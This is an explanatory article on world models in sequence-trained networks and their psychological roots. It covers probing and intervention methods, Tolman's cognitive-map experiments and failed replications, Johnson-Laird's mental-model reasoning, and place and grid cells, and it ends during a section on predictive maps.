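# Cognitive maps, mental models and internal world models in sequence-trained networks

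## What are a cognitive map, a mental model and a world model, and how is a network searched for one?

Cognitive maps, mental models and world models are internal representations, meaning states of a brain or a machine that stand for something outside it. Psychologists supplied the first two ideas. In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry working models of the physical world in their heads, and later that decade Edward Tolman concluded from the behaviour of rats in mazes that the animals had formed something like a map. Neuroscientists have since found cells in the rat brain that fire according to where the animal is. "World model" is the usual term in artificial intelligence. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute internally, now look for such models in networks trained only on sequences, such as the moves of a board game, the turns of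 a route or the words of ordinary text. They ask whether such a network comes to represent whatever produced the sequences, and what would show that it does. Some of the disagreement is over terms, as Andreas (2025) said in his talk *Language Models as World Models?*, though he thought the most important questions were empirical.

### The three concepts

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places or items relate to one another, and it supports routes and inferences that its owner never learned directly. If someone who has walked from the station to the market and from the market to the church can then cut straight across from the church to the station, they know more than the two routes they memorised. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most investigators require a cognitive map to at least place several locations in a single coordinate system, so that an animal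 can compute a path between arbitrary points. A topological map has to include less. It records which places connect, as a metro diagram does, but little about their layout. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* adds that people may also use cognitive maps to reason about things that have no location.

A mental model is an internal representation whose parts and relations mirror those of the situation it stands for. *Episodes, events, and models* explains that people build one when they perceive a scene or follow a description, and then reason from it. For example, the statements "A is left of B" and "B is right of C" leave the order of A and C open. A mental model has to fix that order, so the description fits two separate models, A–C–B and C–A–B (*Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations*). *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird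 and Ragni, 2024) calls mental models "iconic", meaning that their structure corresponds to that of the situation as far as possible. Craik had a weaker requirement, which he illustrated with Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that has the same inputs and outputs as the tides but no structural resemblance to the earth or the moon. The dispute over whether correct output is enough, or the inner structure must also correspond, arises again with neural networks.

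In interpretability, a world model usually means an internal representation of the state of the domain that produces the data. That state is often latent, meaning that it determines what can come next but is not given explicitly in the input. For example, the current position in a chess game determines which moves are legal, but a list of the moves played so far does not show the position directly.

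A cognitive map holds relations that stay fixed, such as the distance between a church and a station, while a mental model holds one particular situation, seen or described, which may change with the next sentence. A world model holds whatever state lies behind the sequence at that moment, so its content depends on the data. The boundaries between the three are not sharp. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) counts the brain's spatial cells as world models too, since in each case some function maps neural activity to an aspect of the real world.

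### Two senses of "world model"

Suppose an environment has a hidden state $s_t$ at time $t$, an action $a_t$ turns that state into the next one, and an observer receives only an observation $x_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \qquad x_t = g(s_t)$$

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), the source of this notation, splits the work of a world model in two. An encoder $h$ recovers a representation of the state from the observations, and a dynamics model $\hat{f}$ computes how that representation changes under an action. If both are right, predicting forward from the encoded state gives the same result as waiting for the true next state and encoding that:

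$$\hat{f}(h(x_t), a_t) = h(x_{t+1})$$

In the narrower sense, a network has a world model if it has something that plays the role of $h$, so that its internal numbers represent the current state. In the wider sense, it also needs $\hat{f}$. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, use the wider sense. So does the survey *World Models* (2026), which defines a world model as a learned representation of an environment's dynamics. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explicitly excludes any static representation that encodes meaning without modelling change. Li and colleagues use the narrower sense, requiring only that a network represent the current state in some nontrivial way, and leave the effects of actions to later work.

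Two readers can therefore agree on an experiment's data but disagree about whether it demonstrates a world model. The mismatch also runs the other way, since Li and colleagues point out that a system called a "world model" by its designers, in the reinforcement-learning sense, need not contain one in the sense Li and colleagues use. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the split as between understanding the present and predicting the future, and gives the example of a video generator that may produce strikingly realistic futures and still lose track of hidden state. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) reports that interpretability research has converged on the narrower sense, while *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) finds no agreed definition in AI at large.

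Mitchell describes a finer scale from Jacob Andreas, which ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. For the solar system, a look-up table returns only stored answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the sun. An orrery, a clockwork model of the moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow, and a simulator that includes gravity can compute how the earth's orbit would change if the sun were heavier.

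### How a network learns from sequences

In a toy example, a porch lamp has two switches and is lit when both point the same way. A log of the porch has four possible entries: "left" or "right" when that switch flips, "car" when a car passes, and "moth" when a moth arrives, which happens only while the lamp is lit. Both switches start down. The log has no entry for the lamp, so the lamp is the latent state.

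A network trains on many such logs by next-item prediction. It receives the entries so far and computes a probability for each possible next entry:

$$P(\text{item}_i \mid \text{item}_1, \dots, \text{item}_{i-1})$$

The training procedure compares these probabilities with the entry that came next. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that entry, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. The procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it transforms its input, to lower the penalty. Li compares this to repeatedly playing a game of guess-the-next-word in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*. Language models train this way on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chatbot developers then train them further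 on curated answers and human rankings.

This procedure never specifies that a lamp exists, and a network could do fairly well without representing one. For instance, it could use the rule that "moth" is always possible right after "moth", though that doesn't help after a run of flips. Such a rule is a heuristic, which means it is local and gives the right output in many cases without representing the whole state.

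Most networks in this debate are transformers. A transformer turns each input item into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions in the sequence (only earlier ones in next-item prediction), and another step processes each position separately. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, differ with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

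The residual stream is the vector that the transformer keeps for each position and updates layer by layer. McCormick (2025) compares it to an assembly line, where each component reads from the stream and then adds something back to it. With only two numbers per position, a stream might start at (1, 0). If an attention step adds (0, 2) and the next step adds (1, −1), the result is (2, 1). Real streams are much longer. Even the small transformers of Chawla and colleagues have 512 numbers per position and eight layers.

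### Reading a state off the activations

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict a chosen variable from a network's activations. In the porch example, they would run logs through the trained network, record its activations after each log, and note whether the lamp was lit at that point. They would then fit the probe to those pairs, leaving the network unchanged, and test the probe on logs that were not used to fit it.

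Here are the activations of two imaginary networks, P and Q, for the four settings of the switches.

| Switches | Lamp | Activations in P | Activations in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| both up | lit | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| both down | lit | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| left up, right down | dark | (1, 2) | (1, −1) |
| left down, right up | dark | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

A linear probe computes only a weighted sum and, for a yes-or-no variable, compares it with a cut-off. For P, the weights 1 and −1 work because the first number minus the second is 1 whenever the lamp is lit and −1 whenever it is dark. For Q, where each number records the position of one switch, no choice of weights and cut-off gets more than three of the four rows right. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network with a hidden layer, gets all four right. It can add the two numbers, take the absolute value, and answer "lit" when the result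 is above 1.

The perfect score on Q may be misleading, because the activations hold only the switches and the probe itself worked out the lamp's state. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, raised this objection to the first nonlinear probes of a network trained on the board game Othello. If the activations were merely a compressed copy of the moves, a powerful enough probe could decode the moves and compute the board on its own. Linear probes are less able to do this kind of computation. Even so, a probe's score needs to be compared with the score that a probe could reach from simple features of the input alone.

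For a variable with a few categories, such as lit or dark, researchers report accuracy, the share of test cases that the probe classifies correctly. The best linear probe on Q has an accuracy of 75 per cent over the four rows. Always answering "dark" would score 50 per cent on those rows, and would score 90 per cent if the porch lamp were dark nine nights in ten.

For a quantity, such as a distance or a date, the usual measure is R-squared, which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always predicting the average. Suppose the true distances are 2, 4 and 6 kilometres and the probe predicts 3, 4 and 5. Its squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, a total of 2. Predicting the average, 4, every time gives squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, a total of 8. R-squared is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. On new data, a bad probe can score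 below 0.

### Changing the activations

A network's activations can carry information that the network doesn't use. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, therefore set two conditions for calling an activation pattern a representation of something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, which a probe can test, and the information must help guide what the network does next. Testing the second condition requires an intervention, in which researchers edit the activations and check whether the output changes as the edited content would lead them to expect.

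In network P, with both switches up, the activations are (2, 1). Subtracting the probe's weights, (1, −1), gives (1, 2), one of the patterns for a dark lamp. If the later layers use this pattern, the probability of "moth" should drop to almost zero, even though the log is the same as before. If the probability doesn't change, the network is computing its prediction from something else. Chawla and colleagues make this kind of edit in transformers by adding a probe's weights, multiplied by a scaling factor, to the residual stream at all eight layers at once. This strengthens the effect, though they acknowledge it may make it too strong. One reason to edit several layers is that they all share the residual stream, so a network may read and rewrite a world model more than once before producing its output.

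Subject-verb agreement is a real example. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb has to agree with "keys", not the nearer noun. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations directly impaired its subject-verb agreement. They also propose that when a model produces a plural verb for a singular subject, researchers can check whether the probe decodes "plural" from the activations, shift them towards "singular", and see whether the model now produces a singular verb. If it does, this is some evidence that the model's internal state had misrepresented the sentence.

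Li and colleagues draw on a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They found that a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they fixed that neuron at zero, the network generated negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the text was positive. A later paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction, but Li and colleagues consider its results unclear.

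### When a representation counts as a world model

Li and colleagues turn these tests into a definition. In the porch example, let $W$ be the porch itself and $M$ the simplified state, lit or dark. Keeping the log is a function $\alpha$ from the porch to the input. The early layers of the network are a function $f_1$ from the input to the activations, and the probe is a function $g$ from the activations to $M$. A direct look at the lamp is a function $\varphi$ from $W$ to $M$. The network contains a world model if the long way round agrees with the direct look:

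$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

Both $g$ and $\varphi$ have to be simple. With no limit on $g$, we would learn almost nothing about the network by applying the definition, because an elaborate probe could do all the computation itself.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no comparably simple function reads the same thing off the input. The lamp's state meets this condition because it depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even, which no weighted sum of the log entries can give. Geography in language models is a harder case, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function reads it off the output. The porch example does not meet this condition, because the lamp's state can be read from the probability of "moth", so the task nearly forces the network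 to compute it. A world model is "causal" if it predicts how some aspect of the output varies, and interventions such as the one on the review network test for this.

Perfect accuracy at the task is neither required nor sufficient under this definition. A program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no use in saying it has a model of the game. They also do not expect the equations to hold exactly in a real network. A probe may perform well above chance and still make errors, and a network may combine a representation of the state with heuristics, in which case the world model explains only part of its behaviour.

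## What evidence led psychologists to posit cognitive maps and mental models?

Tolman developed the idea of a cognitive map in opposition to stimulus-response theory, then the leading account of animal learning in America. On this theory, a rat that learns a maze learns a chain of responses. It reaches a junction (the stimulus) and turns left (the response), and if food follows, the connection between the two gets stronger. A well-trained rat reaches the food quickly because each junction sets off the correct turn, so it doesn't need to know where the food is. In his 1948 article *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*, Tolman compared the brain, as this theory described it, to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming calls to outgoing lines. He thought the brain was more like a map room, and he based this view on about twenty years of experiments.

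### Learning before any reward

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett reported on rats that ran a six-unit maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another only from the third day on, and another only from the seventh. The two groups that started without food entered far fewer blind alleys on the day after they first found it. If food is what strengthens a correct turn, these rats should have learned very little before it appeared, and should then have improved as gradually as the rats fed from the start.

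Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a similar experiment in 1930 with a more difficult maze. As Ormrod (2008) describes it, one group of rats got food each time they completed the maze, a second group never did, and a third group got food only from the eleventh day. On the twelfth day, the third group made about as few errors after one rewarded run as the first group did after eleven. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the learning doesn't show in an animal's behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it.

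Stimulus-response theorists pointed out that the unfed rats did improve a little before any food appeared, and suggested that being lifted out of the maze may have been a small reward. Another reply was that food affects how much a rat wants to reach the end, not how much it learns on the way, but this concedes Tolman's main point. Latent learning still doesn't show that rats have a map, because a rat that had learned junction by junction which alleys were dead ends would do just as well once it had a reason to hurry.

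### Places and turns

Another experiment, described in Hanover College's *Cognitive Psychology*, compared response learning with place learning. Rats started from either of two points and could find food at either of two places. For the response-learning group, the food's location changed with the starting point so that the same turn always led to it. The place-learning group always found food in the same place, so the correct turn depended on where the rat started. Stimulus-response theory predicts that the response-learning group would learn faster, because it had only one turn to learn, but the place-learning group learned much faster.

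This result depended on the room. A year later, Benbow Ritchie, working in Tolman's laboratory, found that rats in a plus-shaped maze were orienting by their home cages, which stood in a fixed position nearby. When he removed the cages, the rats' performance changed dramatically (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*). Frank Restle later proposed that animals can learn both places and responses, and that their surroundings determine which dominates. Animals tend to learn places in a room with many distinctive things to see, and turns in a bare or dark one. Rats with a lot of practice on one route may also shift from relying on places to relying on turns.

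### The sunburst maze

Tolman's best-known evidence for a map comes from an experiment on shortcuts. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) began by conceding that it was hard to distinguish Tolman's earlier theory from its rival. He had written that rats "expect" food at a location, but if this only means that a hungry rat will run down the path it was trained on, then an expectation is just a response tendency. They therefore redefined the word so that a rat expects food at a location if, when its usual path is blocked and several others are open, it takes the one that points directly there. The experiment tested whether any rats met this definition.

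This definition covers only what a rat does, not what is in its head. It gives some support to Delmore (2025), who argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that philosophers and psychologists distort the 1948 article when they read it as an early work of cognitive psychology.

In training, each rat crossed a circular table three feet wide and ran through a short walled alley on the far side. It then turned left, right and right again, and ran five feet to a food box. A 5-watt lamp six inches behind the box, pointing down the last stretch of the path, was the only light in the room. After each rat had completed five runs, the experimenters removed everything beyond the alley, blocked the alley's end, and attached 18 straight paths to the table. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been.

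Each of the 56 rats had one test. They tried the blocked alley, walked around the table and went a little way down several paths, taking almost three and a half minutes on average to choose one. Three rats never chose a path. Of the other 53, 19 (36 per cent) chose path 6. The experimenters counted only the 12 full-length paths, so random choice would have put about 8 per cent of the rats on each. Only 9 per cent took either of the two paths beside the blocked alley, which they would have taken if they had been following a habit of running in that direction.

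The rats may simply have run towards the lamp. Tolman and colleagues replied that a rat needs some landmark to work out where it is, and that the lamp served as one. They also pointed out that only five rats chose path 5 or 7, on either side of the shortcut (path 6). Rats drawn to anything that looked like the lamp at the end of the training route should have chosen these paths nearly as often as path 6.

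That argument is also a problem for the cognitive map explanation. Kim (2022) notes in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that the paths looked identical and were only ten degrees apart, so a rat would need remarkable precision to pick out path 6 by its sense of direction. Gentry and colleagues pointed out in 1947 that a rat using an approximate map should sometimes have taken a neighbouring path. Path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements, should also spread choices around the correct direction, because errors build up in the sum. The rats' choices in the 1946 experiment were therefore too precise for most of the proposed explanations, including Tolman's.

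### Strip maps and comprehensive maps

Tolman used the sunburst result in his 1948 article, where he distinguished two kinds of map. A narrow strip map represents little more than one path from the animal's position to the goal. A broad comprehensive map represents more of the surroundings, so the animal can still reach the goal from a new starting point or when its usual route is closed. Both can produce the same behaviour on a familiar route, so telling them apart requires changing the starting point or the route. Tolman thought rats in the sunburst maze had acquired the comprehensive kind.

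Tolman also listed conditions that make maps narrow: brain damage, too few environmental cues, too much repetition of one route, and too much motivation or frustration. The sunburst experiment took place in a dark, plain room with one lamp, which by his own account was a poor setting for forming a comprehensive map. Duvelle and Grieves add that later research associates such rooms with response learning.

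### The failed replications

Gentry, Brown and Kaplan (1947) made the first attempt to repeat the experiment within a year, using almost the same maze and procedure. None of their rats took path 6. Kim reports that 37.5 per cent took one of the two paths beside the blocked alley. Tolman and colleagues had supposed that the rats that missed the shortcut needed more training, so Gentry's team gave another group nine extra runs. In this group, 30 per cent took a path beside the alley, and again none took path 6.

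It was still possible that the rats hadn't learned the training route well, since that route gave them few chances to make an error. In 1948 Gentry, Brown and Lee trained 80 rats in a maze with eight choice points until the rats averaged 0.35 errors per run. On the test, 52.5 per cent chose a path next to the blocked one, although it led away from the food, and 5 per cent chose the path towards the food.

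Duvelle and Grieves gathered 13 published studies, including the original, which together contained 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. They classified each experiment by the type of path that subjects chose most often, provided the subjects chose it more often than chance would predict.

| Most common choice | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Path beside the blocked route | 32% |
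| No preference above chance | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| Another path with no special feature | 13% |
| Path towards or away from a cue such as a light | 6% |
| Outermost path | 6% |

The figure for shortcuts is probably too high, because it includes experiments in which the shortcut tied with another type of path, and because failed replications are less likely to be published. One of the positive results came from a group of four blind rats.

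Duvelle and Grieves also found little support for the usual explanation of Tolman's result, that the rats headed for the lamp. Several teams moved the lamp and found that people followed it but rats hardly ever did. The lamp could still have guided the rats in 1946, because Tolman and colleagues always put it behind the food, but the later results make this explanation much less convincing. Differences in breed, sex, training or smell don't account for the discrepancy either, and nobody knows why 19 rats took path 6.

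Experiments on people show that the test can also miss knowledge they have. In Wilson and Wilson (2018), *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, three groups of 20 people explored a virtual version of the maze. In the group that always had a light above the goal, four people took the shortcut. In the group with even lighting and no such landmark, one person took it and seven took a path beside the blocked corridor. But the group with the light pointed to the goal no more accurately than the others, and people drew reasonably accurate plans of the maze whichever path they had taken, so those who didn't take the shortcut still knew the layout. When a familiar route is blocked, going around the obstruction is often sensible even for someone with a cognitive map.

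### Simpler explanations of a shortcut

Even a reliable shortcut would not settle the matter. Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, defines a cognitive map in Tolman's sense as a powerful memory of landmarks that allows novel shortcuts, and argues that nobody had conclusively demonstrated one in any animal. Before accepting a shortcut as evidence, an experimenter has to rule out the following explanations:

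- The shortcut isn't new, because the animal has travelled it before.
- The animal is using path integration, which requires no memory of landmarks.
- The animal recognises a familiar landmark from a new angle and heads for it, then finds the goal by whatever method it normally uses nearby.

In 1986 James Gould reported that honeybees trained to visit two feeding sites flew directly from one to the other. Other teams failed to reproduce this, or succeeded only when the bees at one site could see prominent landmarks at the other. In a 1973 study, Emil Menzel carried each chimpanzee around a familiar enclosure while an experimenter hid food, and the chimpanzee later collected the food without retracing the route. Bennett finds this an impressive feat of memory, but argues that the chimpanzees too could have used landmarks, walking towards ones they recognised and searching from there.

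Bennett reviewed claims about insects, birds, rodents, primates and people, and in every case at least one of these explanations remained possible. He also found that writers were using the term "cognitive map" in incompatible ways. Randy Gallistel, for example, counts any representation of space in an animal's nervous system as a cognitive map, so by his definition even an animal that knows only fixed routes has one. Bennett concluded that researchers should stop using the term.

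Sherry (1996) noted in *Middle-Scale Navigation* that papers in the same journal issue ranged from Bennett's complete rejection of cognitive maps to new proposals about how the brain produces them. Duvelle and Grieves, despite their verdict on the sunburst maze, think the wider theory is safe because it also rests on other behavioural experiments and on brain recordings, including those of place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular location. Kim cites newer behavioural evidence from Harten and colleagues (2020), who found that bats flew home by direct routes that appeared to be new, though he adds that the bats might have used a landmark nobody noticed. Nicholas Mackintosh argued in 2002 that how animals find their way is a more interesting question than whether cognitive maps exist.

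Bennett makes a strong case against inferring a map from a shortcut alone. This doesn't show that animals lack maps, because an animal with a map could also use landmarks and path integration. Behaviour can rule out some explanations, but researchers need to know what the animal represents internally to choose between the rest.

### From Craik's small-scale model to Johnson-Laird

Craik's case for internal models was theoretical. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he divided reasoning about the world into three steps. A person translates an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back by acting on it or checking it against events. An engineer who calculates whether a bridge will hold does this on paper. Craik proposed that the nervous system does something similar with a "small-scale model" of external reality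 and of the organism's own possible actions. An animal with such a model could try out several actions in its head and choose one before the situation arose. Craik's model is close to the wider sense of "world model" because it has to simulate future states as well as represent the present.

Philip Johnson-Laird applied the idea to language and logic, most fully in *Mental Models* (1983). According to a University at Buffalo reading list, one of his earlier articles was the first in a journal to present mental models as both the result of comprehension and the starting point of deduction. On this theory, someone who hears a description builds a model of the situation and uses it to draw a conclusion that wasn't stated. They then look for another model that fits the description but makes the conclusion false, and if there isn't one, the conclusion follows.

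Johnson-Laird (1985), in *Logical Thinking*, distinguishes the rapid, unconscious inferences people make while following a text from the deliberate ones they make to solve a problem. In experiments he reports, children were often poor at making rapid inferences, and this ability was one of the differences between good and bad readers.

### One arrangement or two

Suppose someone describes a desk with the following premises:

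1. The lamp is to the right of the clock.
2. The book is to the left of the clock.
3. The pen is in front of the book.
4. The key is in front of the lamp.

Where is the pen in relation to the key? The premises fit only one left-to-right order: book, clock, lamp. The pen is in front of the book and the key is in front of the lamp, so the pen is to the left of the key.

Changing one word in premise 2, so that the book is to the left of the *lamp*, makes the description fit two arrangements, because the book may then be on either side of the clock.

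| Premise 2 | Back row, left to right | Front row, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Book left of clock | book, clock, lamp | pen, empty, key |
| Book left of lamp | book, clock, lamp | pen, empty, key |
| Book left of lamp | clock, book, lamp | empty, pen, key |

The answer is the same because the pen is to the left of the key in both arrangements. But to be sure, a reasoner has to hold both arrangements in mind, or build one and then check the other, so the theory predicts that the changed problem is harder. *An overview of the mental model theory* lists among its main predictions both this and people's tendency to focus on one possible model and overlook the rest.

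The rival account is that people reason with formal rules, much as a logician writes a proof. Lance Rips set out a theory of this kind in *The Psychology of Proof* (1994). The mind stores each premise in a form similar to a sentence and applies rules to it, such as this one:

$$\text{left}(x, y) \ \text{and} \ \text{left}(y, z) \ \Rightarrow \ \text{left}(x, z)$$

For the original desk, a reasoner must turn "the lamp is to the right of the clock" into "the clock is to the left of the lamp" and then use this rule to derive that the book is to the left of the lamp. In the changed version, premise 2 is that the book is to the left of the lamp. This makes the proof shorter, so a theory that measures difficulty by the number of steps predicts that the changed version is easier.

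Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird tested this contrast in 1989. Their participants gave more correct answers when the premises fitted one arrangement than when they fitted two, even though both kinds of problem had a definite answer. This supports the model theory, but a defender of rules could reply that premise 1 isn't needed in the changed problem and may make it harder by distracting people. A fairer comparison would add an equally irrelevant premise to the one-arrangement problem.

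Another change to the desk leads to a prediction about the errors people make. If the book stays to the left of the lamp but the key is in front of the *clock*, the premises allow two arrangements. The pen is to the left of the key in one and to the right of it in the other, so the premises don't settle how the two are related. Someone who builds only one arrangement will confidently give an answer that is true of that arrangement but doesn't follow from the premises. These errors are more informative than low scores because they match the specific model at which the reasoner stopped.

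Johnson-Laird found a similar pattern outside spatial problems. Scott Young (2024), in *science of mental models*, gives an example with two premises: none of the artists is a beekeeper, and all of the beekeepers are chemists. Many people conclude that none of the chemists is an artist. That holds if the artists and the chemists are separate groups, but the premises also allow some or all of the artists to be chemists. Very few people reach the valid conclusion that some of the chemists are not artists, which holds in all three cases because the beekeepers are chemists but not artists. By contrast, people quickly solve a problem about authors, bakers and bowlers that needs only one model.

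Memory experiments provide evidence that doesn't depend on counting steps in a proof. In 1982 Kannan Mani and Johnson-Laird had people read descriptions of layouts and then tested their memory. People remembered the layout better when the description fitted only one, and the wording better when it fitted several, as if they had then given up on building a model and kept the sentences instead. *Spatial mental models* (Tversky, 1991) cites this study among several in which readers retained the spatial relations of a scene when its description was complete and coherent. It also suggests that people can use both mental models and representations of the wording, depending on the text.

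If verbal reasoning uses spatial models, then teaching people to think spatially should improve it. *Spatial reasoning*, a page by proponents of the model theory, reports that a team led by Rob Cortes confirmed this prediction with high-school students in Virginia, in research published in 2022. Such a transfer is good evidence that verbal and spatial reasoning share something. It is weaker evidence that people build and compare models as Johnson-Laird describes, because they could also use spatial skills to keep track of the steps in a proof.

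### Tests for a map or a model

Latent learning experiments test whether an animal can use what it has learned to make a response that was never rewarded. A sequence-trained network receives a training signal for every item it predicts, so it cannot pass this test by predicting well. It would have to use what it learned from prediction to answer a kind of question it was never scored on during training.

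Researchers test networks for novel shortcuts by training them on some routes and asking for others. Bennett's objections still apply, but the first, that the route may not be new, is easier to answer for a network than for an animal. Researchers can search a network's training data for the route, whereas no one can follow a wild chimpanzee from birth to check that a path is new to it. They can also decide which landmarks, if any, appear in the input. A network might still produce a correct new route by joining familiar pieces according to local rules, which is the main issue with transformers trained on routes.

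To show that a model's structure mirrors its target, researchers need to find states inside the system that stand for the target's parts, and show that the relations between those states correspond to the relations between the parts. Correct output cannot establish this, as Kelvin's tide predictor illustrates.

Johnson-Laird's problems test whether a reasoner can work out an unstated fact by inspecting a mental model. An experimenter gives premises that imply a relation without stating it, asks for the relation, and varies the number of arrangements the premises allow independently of the number of steps needed to prove the answer. If errors increase with the number of arrangements, and wrong answers tend to be true in one of them, the results favour mental models over rules of inference as the explanation. The same problems can be used to test how a language model understands a text, although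 one trained on many such puzzles may have learned the answers from their wording.

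## How do place cells and grid cells represent space?

Recordings from the brain can avoid Bennett's objections to evidence from behaviour. John O'Keefe began recording from the hippocampus of moving rats at University College London around 1970. Surgeons already knew that this structure, deep in the temporal lobe, was important for memory, because patients who lost it and the tissue around it on both sides became profoundly amnesic.

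### Place cells

O'Keefe and his student John Dostrovsky recorded single neurons in freely moving rats. The rats foraged for scattered food, which gave them a reason to visit every part of an enclosure (*The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*). If an experimenter marks the rat's position each time a neuron fires, the marks for some neurons cluster in one region. O'Keefe called these neurons place cells, and the region where one fires is its place field. The first paper, in 1971, described only eight place cells. A place cell tends to fire only when the rat's head is inside the field, whichever way the rat is facing (*Is there a pilot in the brain?*).

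A single cell shows little more than whether the rat is in one region, but many cells together give its position quite precisely. Suppose three cells have fields centred 20, 40 and 60 cm along a corridor, and at some moment they fire at 2, 8 and 6 spikes per second. A simple estimate of the rat's position is the average of the field centres, weighted by firing rate:

$$\frac{2 \times 20 + 8 \times 40 + 6 \times 60}{2 + 8 + 6} = 45 \text{ cm}$$

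As with a probe on an artificial network, this doesn't show that the rat uses the information.

In their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued that place cells may constitute the map Tolman had proposed. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* points out that place cells keep firing in the same place after experimenters remove some of the landmarks, so they don't depend on any one of those cues. This is evidence that each cell doesn't simply respond to whatever the rat sees or smells at that spot.

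Two place cells with neighbouring fields need not be neighbours in the hippocampus, so the word "map" can mislead (*The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance*). *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* therefore defines a map more abstractly, as neural activity that corresponds to the real world in such a way that operations on it yield inferences, such as the shortest path from A to B. Place cells only partly fit this definition. One cell would show when someone was at the church and another when they were at the station, and overlapping fields would show that two places were close, but place cells do not give the distance or direction between places far apart, and a shortcut requires both.

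### Grid cells

*Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues, 2005) reported cells that looked more like a system of measurement. The recordings came from the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. A grid cell there fires at many locations, which together form a lattice of equilateral triangles over the whole floor. The lattices of neighbouring grid cells have the same spacing and orientation but are offset from one another. *Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells* compares these lattices to sheets of graph paper stapled together, and adds that the relations between cells persist from one environment to the next.

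A grid cell's pattern repeats, so the cell cannot identify a position by itself, and neither can a group of cells with the same spacing. Grid cells come in several such groups, called modules, and each has its own spacing. Suppose one module's pattern repeats every 30 cm along a 120 cm corridor and another's every 40 cm. If the rat is 10 cm past a repeat of the first pattern, it could be at 10, 40, 70 or 100 cm. If it is also 30 cm past a repeat of the second, it could be at 30, 70 or 110 cm. Only 70 cm fits both. Together the two modules can identify every position in the corridor, because 120 cm is the first distance at which both patterns start again.

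The regular spacing suggests that grid cells could measure distance. Schøyen, Beshkov and colleagues (2025), in *Hexagons all the way down*, tested this in a mathematical model. They adjusted the offsets between the cells of one module so that equal steps in any direction would change the module's activity by equal amounts. A single module could do this for flat space, and the best offsets formed a regular hexagonal pattern. This shows only that grid cells could measure distance in flat space, not that the brain uses them this way. *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats* reports that the firing fields had no such regular arrangement when rats climbed through a three-dimensional lattice, which challenges the view that a regular grid is essential to the brain's map.

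### How movement updates the code

Path integration fits this code well, because each module only has to add the latest movement to its own offset, and no cell has to store the total distance. If the rat at 70 cm runs another 20 cm, the offset in the 30 cm module goes from 10 to 30, which is the same as 0, and the offset in the 40 cm module goes from 30 to 50, which is the same as 10. The only position in the corridor with both offsets is 90 cm.

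The brain also needs signals for direction and speed. Bjørheim (2006) describes a follow-up study that found two more types of cell alongside the grid cells. Head-direction cells signal which way the animal is facing, and "conjunctive" cells combine direction with place and speed. The researchers thought the conjunctive cells probably help shift activity from one set of grid cells to the next as the animal moves.

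In the standard model of this process, grid cells that are active at similar positions excite one another and inhibit the rest, which keeps the activity in a single bump. As the animal moves across a floor, the bump can move in two directions, and it returns to its starting point when the animal has moved one grid spacing in either. The bump's possible positions therefore form a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. Recordings from rats support this model. The joint activity of a module lay on a torus, and each cell kept its position on the torus between environments and during sleep, when the rat wasn't moving and could see no landmarks.

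Because errors build up in path integration, the animal also has to correct its estimate whenever it recognises somewhere familiar.

### Place cells as predictions

*The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) proposes that a place cell's firing rate reflects how soon and how often the animal can expect to be at a location. This could account for some properties of place cells that are hard to explain if the cells encode only the animal's current position, such as the way their fields change shape when a rat repeatedly runs in one direction.

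Their proposal uses the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 as an intermediate between two approaches to reinforcement learning (*Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations*). A model-based learner simulates possible futures before it acts, which is flexible but slow. A model-free learner stores a single value for each place, which is fast to use but must be relearned if the food moves. The successor representation instead stores, for each pair of places, how many times the animal can expect to visit the second if it starts from the first, with later visits counting for less.

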